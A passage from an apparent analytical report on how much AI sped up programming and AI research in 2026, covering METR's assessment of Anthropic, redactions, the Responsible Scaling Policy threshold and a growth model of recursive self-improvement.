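When the elasticity σ is close to zero, code and other work are like bicycle frames and wheels, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is large, one can replace the other. When σ is 1, this becomes the Cobb–Douglas function again.

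Nobody knows σ for AI research, but Kwa found that it hardly matters when *M* is 8. Let *g* be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, then

*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1).

For each value of σ, he finds the *g* that makes *M* equal to 8 and then calculates *U*.

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up of coding, *g* | Share of time on coding with AI | Researcher uplift, *U* |
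|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as coding gets faster. An eightfold rise in their code output would then require an enormous speed-up, which would free most of their coding time for other things. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the rise. The uplift is almost the same in both cases.

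The title of the note refers to the reason. Near σ = 1, a change in σ alters the logarithm of *U* by about

β(1−β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1).

The term in square brackets is zero when ln *M* = 2, or *M* = e² ≈ 7.39. Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. If the company had reported a threefold or thirtyfold rise, the unknown elasticity would have mattered much more.

AI probably helps less with code in which mistakes have serious consequences. To account for this, Kwa divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts and assumes that when AI makes programmers eight times as fast at low-stakes code, it makes them only twice as fast at high-stakes code. This lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. He estimates about 2.5 and thinks that less than 2 is unlikely.

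His result is much more sensitive to other assumptions than to σ. He chose β = ½ because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The Cobb–Douglas uplift is exactly 2 if coding took a third of researchers' time before AI, and about 1.5 if it took a fifth.

Kwa also assumes that a new line of code is as valuable as an old one. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 lowers Kwa's range to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the amount of real code has grown only about 2.5-fold. The square root of that is about 1.6. Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible, but he thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single metric.

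A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that assuming researchers use their time optimally may imply that they write no wasted code. Kwa uses the assumption to rule out very low elasticities. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law would cap the uplift at 2 when β = ½. Kwa rejects that case because a sensible researcher would then at most double her output of code. But people who can produce code with almost no effort may well produce far more than their research needs.

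Even a correct estimate of researcher uplift would not measure how much the whole company speeds up, because research also needs computing power. Kwa's figure of 2.83 is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

### Trials with and without AI

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

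They used models from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

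METR considers even these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this problem worse.

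Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The average saving is 31%. If he leaves the three tasks on which AI helps most out of a trial, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of only 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but can't tell by how much. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

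### Why people misjudge their own gains

The first trial gives good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates, since on average they were wrong even about whether AI had helped. In METR's later survey, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR (2026) notes that its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier mistake in mind.

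Even honest, careful programmers can overestimate how much AI increases their output. If an agent builds a chart in one hour that would have taken a programmer 20, she may report a twentyfold gain. But she might never have made the chart by hand, and if it is worth only as much as two hours of her usual work, her gain is twofold. She may also remember the minutes when the agent was writing code more clearly than the time she spent waiting for it and correcting its work.

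The wording of the question matters too. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. In February, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20%. The two figures can both be right, because Amodei was talking about weaker models and a different quantity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests surveying employees who understand what each kind of uplift means, ideally through an outside party.

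Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat below four. The 12-fold estimate its staff later gave METR needs the same caution. The rise in these estimates is better evidence than their level, because some of the bias probably stays the same from one survey to the next.

### A company that set out to double its output

Records of finished work avoid this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a bundle of changes that a programmer submits for others to review. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a public target for engineers to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The company provided AI tools without spending limits.

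The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. By then, AI was writing about 90% of them. To isolate the effect of AI, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use.

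The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods attribute too much of the steep rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. Their preferred estimate has the same problem, though to a lesser degree. If a new model made everyone more productive in the same month, comparing colleagues with one another would miss much of the improvement.

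Programmers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, though a target of this kind gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The effect was much larger in projects started since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, which could be chance). This may help explain why METR's first trial, which studied developers on mature projects, found a slowdown.

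He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because this company had unusually good conditions for using AI. The case also resembles the earlier example of the programmer and her feature. AI's share of the work reached 90%, while the preferred estimate is that developers' output rose by about half, and nobody measured the value of the additional work.

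### More code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the gains through to finished software. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and compared those who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had been active a year earlier. Using the earlier period reduces the chance that the comparison group included undetected AI users.

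| What developers produced | Output with AI, relative to output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at almost every step from a line of code to a finished release. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks where people still have to review, combine and test what the agents write. They checked that developers don't just adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. Adopting a paid GitHub subscription without AI features had no lasting effect, and adopting Docker, a popular non-AI tool, raised commits by 23%.

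Excluding agents that work on their own, AI raised commits by about 140% and releases by 30%. The usual summary compares that 30% with a 180% rise in coding activity, which slightly exaggerates the gap because the 180% includes commits by those agents, for which the study has no release estimate. A release can also contain more than it used to, so a team that puts out one version a month may deliver more features without releasing more often.

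Other details suggest smaller gains for professionals. The study averages each developer's percentage change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a full-time engineer. Agents that work alongside a developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but 62% among the most active.

The study's estimate that AI's output substitutes poorly for human effort, with an elasticity of 0.25, is also a problem for Kwa's argument. Kwa thinks anything below 0.5 is implausible. With an elasticity of 0.25 in his model, researchers could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made them about 270 times as fast at coding. This doesn't refute him, since the two models define their inputs differently, but it suggests that many of Anthropic's extra lines are worth less than the old ones.

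Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the new software. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in the iPhone, Android or Chrome stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be poor, or people may have no more time and attention for apps than before.

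These results are a poor basis for predicting far ahead. The developers in the study adopted their tools in 2025 or earlier, and the data on their coding end in March 2026. The effect of Claude Code rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so later models have probably increased it again. Agents are also starting to take over steps that come after writing code. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer advises companies to find out where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there.

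### A new version of Bun in eleven days

A 2026 project shows how large the gain can be when those later steps are easy to automate. Bun is a popular toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and that he did much of the work with Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had not yet released.

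The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner divided the work among 64 copies of Claude, which translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Two adversarial reviews checked each commit for faults. The result did not compile (turn into a working program) at first, and Claude took about 12 more hours to fix roughly 1,600 errors. In an account quoted by Willison (2026), Sumner says he spent most of the project's 11 days monitoring the agents, reading their output for problems and telling Claude how to change the process.

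The translation added more than a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need 2,000 hours to read them, which is about a working year. Sumner relied instead on AI reviewers and a test suite with a million checks, which worked equally well for either language. The old program also fully specified what the new one had to do. Few projects have either advantage. The case is strong evidence about the time AI can save on a very large, well-specified task, but much weaker evidence about ordinary software development, where deciding what to build is much of the work.

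### Who reads the code

When agents write code faster than people can read it, a team has to let work pile up, review it less carefully or have AI review it. The company that He and colleagues studied did some of each. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

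Since the total also tripled, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is reassuring but only rules out a sudden fall in quality. A design that makes the program harder to change, or a security flaw nobody has found yet, would not show up in that measure.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but weighting the figures by contributor removes that gap. For what the paper calls "fleet operators", however, the review rate fell from about 50% before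 coding agents came into use to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI received no explicit review, and that those from people without responsibility for the code went through fastest.

Anthropic also says that human review has become a bottleneck. Claude now checks every proposed code change before the company merges it. When Anthropic applied this check to past code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. The check is a useful addition to human review, but it would have missed about two-thirds of those bugs. If a company removes the bottleneck by having people read less code, its output rises but its staff understand less of what they are building.

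### Which claims hold

AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, and no independent evidence casts doubt on that. Programmers who use current agents also get substantially more done. For a well-equipped software company in the spring of 2026, a reasonable estimate is about 50% more pull requests per developer. People who still cite the 19% slowdown as evidence about current tools are mistaken.

Claims that programmers have become four or eight times as productive don't hold up, because they rely on people's own estimates or on counting lines of code. A productivity increase of between 1.5 and 3 times for researchers at Anthropic by the middle of 2026 is consistent with the evidence. A twofold increase is plausible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. The claim that AI has already given the public much more useful software has the least support.

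That last finding matters less for AI research than for the software industry. An AI company doesn't need to find customers for the code behind an experiment, and that code may only need to run once. Faster programming can therefore help researchers more directly than it helps app developers. Researchers still have to decide which experiments are worth running and whether to believe the results.

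## Whether AI progress has sped up, and why

AI doesn't necessarily improve twice as fast when researchers get twice as much done, because the easy ideas run out and a large training run takes months no matter how quickly its code was written. For reasons like these, METR thought it was unlikely to find a clear acceleration at Anthropic. But after 11 weeks working there, most of the METR staff on the project believed that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI.

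METR's assessment is the most detailed outside evidence on premise 1 of the case for alarm, but it is unusually hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. Their time added up to about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

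Anthropic showed METR its training compute, headcount, spending on agents, staff surveys and records of how much more efficient its training methods had become. The list that Mowshowitz quotes also includes data on which employees were responsible for particular advances. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded especially sensitive topics.

The most valuable data were probably the test scores of three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. Rodriguez notes that all three were better than any model the public had seen. People who could study only released models were therefore working from older data.

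METR calculated from the scores that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its staff then weighed everything they had seen and judged that the pace in October 2026 was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team did not fully agree, and the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

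### How the slope comparison works

The scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In outline, METR plotted the score of each Anthropic model against its date, then divided the slope after October 2025 by the slope before it to get the acceleration. The index's arbitrary unit does not affect the result, because a different unit would change both slopes by the same factor.

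If the AECI uses the same formula as Epoch's index, a steady rise in the score multiplies a model's odds of answering a given question by a constant factor each year. If that factor is 3, a 10% chance of answering a hard question (odds of 1 to 9) becomes 25% after one year (1 to 3) and 50% after two (1 to 1). At twice the pace, the chance reaches 50% after one year. METR means this kind of change when it says that Anthropic made about two years of historical progress in the past year.

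METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks and with some models left out. Rodriguez says that almost every version still gave a result of around two, but Bot Mutiny reports a full range of 1.1 to 2.9. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it sped up.

The newest models also raised the estimate. In September, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's estimate in the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks these internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued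 at the same rate, though he accepts that one could argue for it from public models alone.

### Why METR doesn't credit computing power

Anthropic uses more training compute than it did a year ago, but a steady rise in compute produces a steady rise in scores. Compute could explain why scores began to rise faster only if it had also begun to grow faster. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas of the company's work and is confident that this did not happen.

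By a rough calculation, training compute would have had to grow about 27-fold a year, instead of threefold, to double the pace of progress on its own. METR would almost certainly have noticed growth that fast. Historically, training compute and algorithmic efficiency have each grown a little more than threefold a year, so each has supplied about half of the growth in effective compute. If scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and efficiency keeps improving at its old rate, compute would have to contribute three times as much as before to double the overall pace. Its yearly growth factor would therefore have to be the cube of the old one.

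The same arithmetic shows why METR's finding is surprising. If growth in compute did not speed up, progress from better methods would have to be about three times as fast as before for the overall rate of progress to double. Even a 1.4-fold increase in the overall rate would require progress from better methods to be 1.8 times as fast.

METR also considered whether more staff, a new source of data or a major research breakthrough explained the acceleration. Any of these could have started it, but according to Rodriguez, none explains why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If that share is measured on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues based their November forecast on the same figure. With METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 for the overall speed-up, AI's contribution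 would be a factor of 1.2 or 2.4.

The timing of the acceleration is weaker evidence for AI's role than it looks. Rodriguez notes that the trend steepened around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share grew afterwards. In its August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up came mostly from something other than AI. The claim that AI is the main cause therefore depends on what happened during 2026.

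Interviews suggest how AI could have had this effect. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company was finding very promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This method suits fields where experiments are easy to score, and every attempt uses computing power. METR's conclusion about compute concerns training, so some of a company's speed could still come from spending far more on running agents and small experiments.

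### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain in productivity to METR, twice what they had estimated a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. The numbers come partly from informal Slack polls. METR calls them very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

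In METR's spring survey, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of their work's value were between 1.4 and 2 times what it would be without AI. People who feel 12 times as productive may be thinking mostly of speed.

Even if the 12-fold estimate is correct, it is consistent with a doubling of the company's pace. By Amdahl's law, a 12-fold speed-up on 55% of the work and none on the rest makes the whole job about twice as fast. At an AI company, the rest includes waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. But changing the 55% share could produce almost any company-wide figure below 12, so the polls are little help in deciding between company-wide speed-ups of 1.3 and 3.

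### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, which they did.

The public version leaves out most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate AI's share of the speed-up or judge whether METR overlooked something that will soon slow progress. METR says people have to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

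Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk that worried METR. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

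The road-map argument is strong for a list of the training methods that saved the most compute. It is weaker for the share of progress that METR attributes to AI, which would do little to help a competitor copy Anthropic. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report and backs Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena the company.

The redactions also distort the public debate. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that the test scores are just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. Critics can therefore find real faults in the published analysis without refuting METR's conclusion, and METR can't show them the evidence that persuaded it.

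### Disputes over the size of the speed-up

Toby Ord has made the most serious objection to the published estimate. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Suppose Anthropic's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in the past year. If five of the 19 points came from the jump to Mythos, the underlying rise was 14 points, or 1.4 times the old rate, which matches Ord's ratio. But Anthropic also moved to larger training runs before October 2025. If the earlier two years' 20 points included a similar jump of five, the old underlying rate was only 7.5 points a year, and the ratio is back to about 1.9. Ord's correction therefore matters only to the extent that the jump to Mythos was larger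 than earlier jumps.

The baseline is also disputed. METR gets 1.4 instead of 1.9 when it includes models from all developers. It says this may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's early models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but Rodriguez reports that he came away convinced.

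| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR staff, from all the evidence | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, range of alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for the jump to Mythos | 1.4 |

Epoch's public index shows even less acceleration. Its frontier score rose by about 14 points a year over the two years to September 2026, and by only slightly more, about 16 a year, between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The speed-up Epoch found came earlier, with the reasoning models of 2024.

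Both findings can be right. Epoch's trend follows the best public model from any company, while METR's follows one company and includes models that were not yet public. If the frontier rises 15 points in a year, a company that starts five points behind and ends level with it gains 20 points, even though the industry has not sped up. Anthropic's internal models will also not affect Epoch's trend until they or their successors are public. If Anthropic's new pace is real and lasting, and not just catching up, the public frontier should start to rise faster during 2027.

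A more basic limit is that all these scores come from well-specified problems that are easy to grade, and nobody knows whether messier work has sped up as much. METR lists this as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. It says it may also have underestimated it, because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than what models achieve. For example, Rodriguez reports METR's point that growth in AI systems' mathematics scores has not sped up much, even during a period of progress on Millennium Prize problems.

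The published scores alone support a speed-up by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 at Anthropic, and little speed-up across the industry. METR's staff saw far more evidence, which made them take the twofold figure more seriously. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate and had expected to find a smaller effect. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year and now says he was seriously wrong. A factor near two is a reasonable best guess for Anthropic, though it rests on expert judgment rather than a measurement that others can check.

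### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

The exact figure matters because Anthropic has tied a threshold to it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, includes plans for tighter security and monitoring once AI dramatically accelerates research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach that point. Anthropic might have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress might double, so that one year brings as much as two would have at baseline.

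Doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, as the policy notes. For the policy to apply, it must also be plausible that automated research, rather than new staff or more compute, accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic need not wait for the doubling to happen, since the policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" it.

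Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The second comparison makes the baseline stricter. Suppose scores normally rose by 10 points a year without significant help from AI but once rose at a rate of 12 for an extended period. Doubling the pace would then require 24 points a year rather than 20. If the non-AI causes of progress in late 2025 produced a fast enough period of growth, scores could rise twice as fast as their old average and still fall short of the threshold.

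### Two versions of the August report

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it.

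Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report, which covered events up to 15 July, that its research was significantly faster with AI, though not yet twice as fast. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in that rating because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

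A private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR worked through the private figures and found that one leading indicator gave an acceleration of 1.97.

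Although 1.97 is less than two, the difference is 1.5%, and any estimate of this kind is uncertain by at least tens of percent. "Roughly two" would have given readers a much better idea of how close Anthropic was to its threshold. METR reached the same view and said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

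METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. METR's complaint was about the threshold, which it thinks Anthropic had plausibly crossed by then, although most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, lean toward thinking it had not.

The review happened because Anthropic invited METR in. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not, and says he would have done so. Without METR's access, nobody outside Anthropic would have known how narrowly the company had judged itself to be below the threshold.

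### The threshold declared met

The next statements came in documents for Anthropic's planned sale of shares. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 and revised it twice in about two weeks.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic said about the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report | Less than a factor of two |
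| 26 October | Prospectus | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and the company might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold |

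Anthropic said on 10 November that it had based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner explains that this is compatible with the company's statement a day earlier, because the system card covered one model and the amendment covered where the research was heading. The amendment also removed a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

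A company has good reason to base its decisions on expectations, because benchmark scores appear only after the research behind a model is finished. If it waits for them, it will recognise an acceleration late, as Anthropic admits it already has. But expectations are even harder to check than test scores. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its forecasts are among the material it removed from METR's assessment.

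METR's findings suggest that the determination was sensible. The pace of progress had about doubled, AI appeared to be the main cause, and METR saw no strong sign that the acceleration would soon stop. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from its assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had mixed incentives. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the company had a legal reason to disclose the risk even if it was unsure. But faster research is also part of what it is selling them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the core business plan in the filing is to have AI improve AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

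Declaring the threshold met was a serious step, but Anthropic did little to publicize it. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. A week earlier, McCandlish had promised an analysis of the company's pace, where it stood relative to the policy, and new security and safety measures.

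### How much of the research AI leads

AI companies also publish figures for how much of their research AI does. These figures describe a likely cause of an acceleration but don't measure its size. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work, so bias in how Claude judges its own contribution could affect the result.

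METR learned from Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish takes METR to have found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. The 26% measures a share of the work and not its importance, so it is consistent with this finding if Claude leads many routine projects and few of the decisive ones.

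The index is also a weak basis for predicting dates. Benjamin Todd extrapolated it and found that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in about February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 50% by October 2026 and 90% around February 2027. Two points are too few to tell which shape is right, and the last few percent may be much harder to automate than the first 26.

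In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and, according to The Indian Express, claims "strong progress" toward this.

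The word "intern" may suggest more independence than the system has. Help Net Security reported in September that agents needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. OpenAI's overall success rate for tasks of that length was 35% in October. If agents still needed intervention as often, they completed fewer than one in five of these tasks on their own.

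OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for AI self-improvement, but that rating is the company's judgment of what one model can do and does not show how much faster OpenAI's research has become. METR assessed only Anthropic, so its findings do not test OpenAI's claims.

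## Whether the speed-up would feed on itself

If Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI, each new model should also speed up work on the next. That could double the pace a second time, and then a third. Further gains could also be small, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Premise 2 of the case for alarm is that AI's help grows faster than the difficulty.

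### When growth accelerates

Let *S* be the algorithmic efficiency of a company's software, *L* the research labour it uses (people and AI together) and *K* the compute it has for experiments. In a standard economic model of research, the growth rate of *S* is

*g* = *a* × (*L*^α × *K*^(1−α))^λ × *S*^(−β).

The bracket combines labour and compute into a single research input, and α is the weight of labour in it, between 0 and 1. When α = 1, this is the equation Chan and colleagues used. The parameter λ measures how much extra research input helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Everything else, such as the talent of the staff, goes into the constant *a*.

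Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI labour those chips supply. *L* then rises in proportion to *S* while *K* stays the same. The growth rate is proportional to *S*^(αλ−β), so it rises over time only if αλ is greater than β.

Chan and colleagues' average values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, if compute for experiments doesn't matter (α = 1), the exponent is 1.40 − 1.01 = +0.39. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, nine doublings then take about 17 months. If labour and compute matter equally (α = ½), the exponent is 0.70 − 1.01 = −0.31. Each doubling then takes 24% longer than the last, and nine doublings take more than nine years.

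The boundary between the two cases is α = 0.72, and small differences near that value matter a great deal. The table shows how long progress would take to become ten times as fast, again assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Weight of compute in research (1 − α) | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 months |
| 10% | 25 months |
| 20% | 4.6 years |
| 25% | 12 years |
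| 28% or more | never |

Zvi Mowshowitz warns that small changes in how fast things accelerate can dramatically change when they happen. Here, a shift of ten percentage points in one hard-to-measure number adds more than two years.

Companies' spending offers a rough clue that compute has a large weight. If a company spends its money sensibly, an input's weight equals its share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put α, the weight on researchers' work, near one third.

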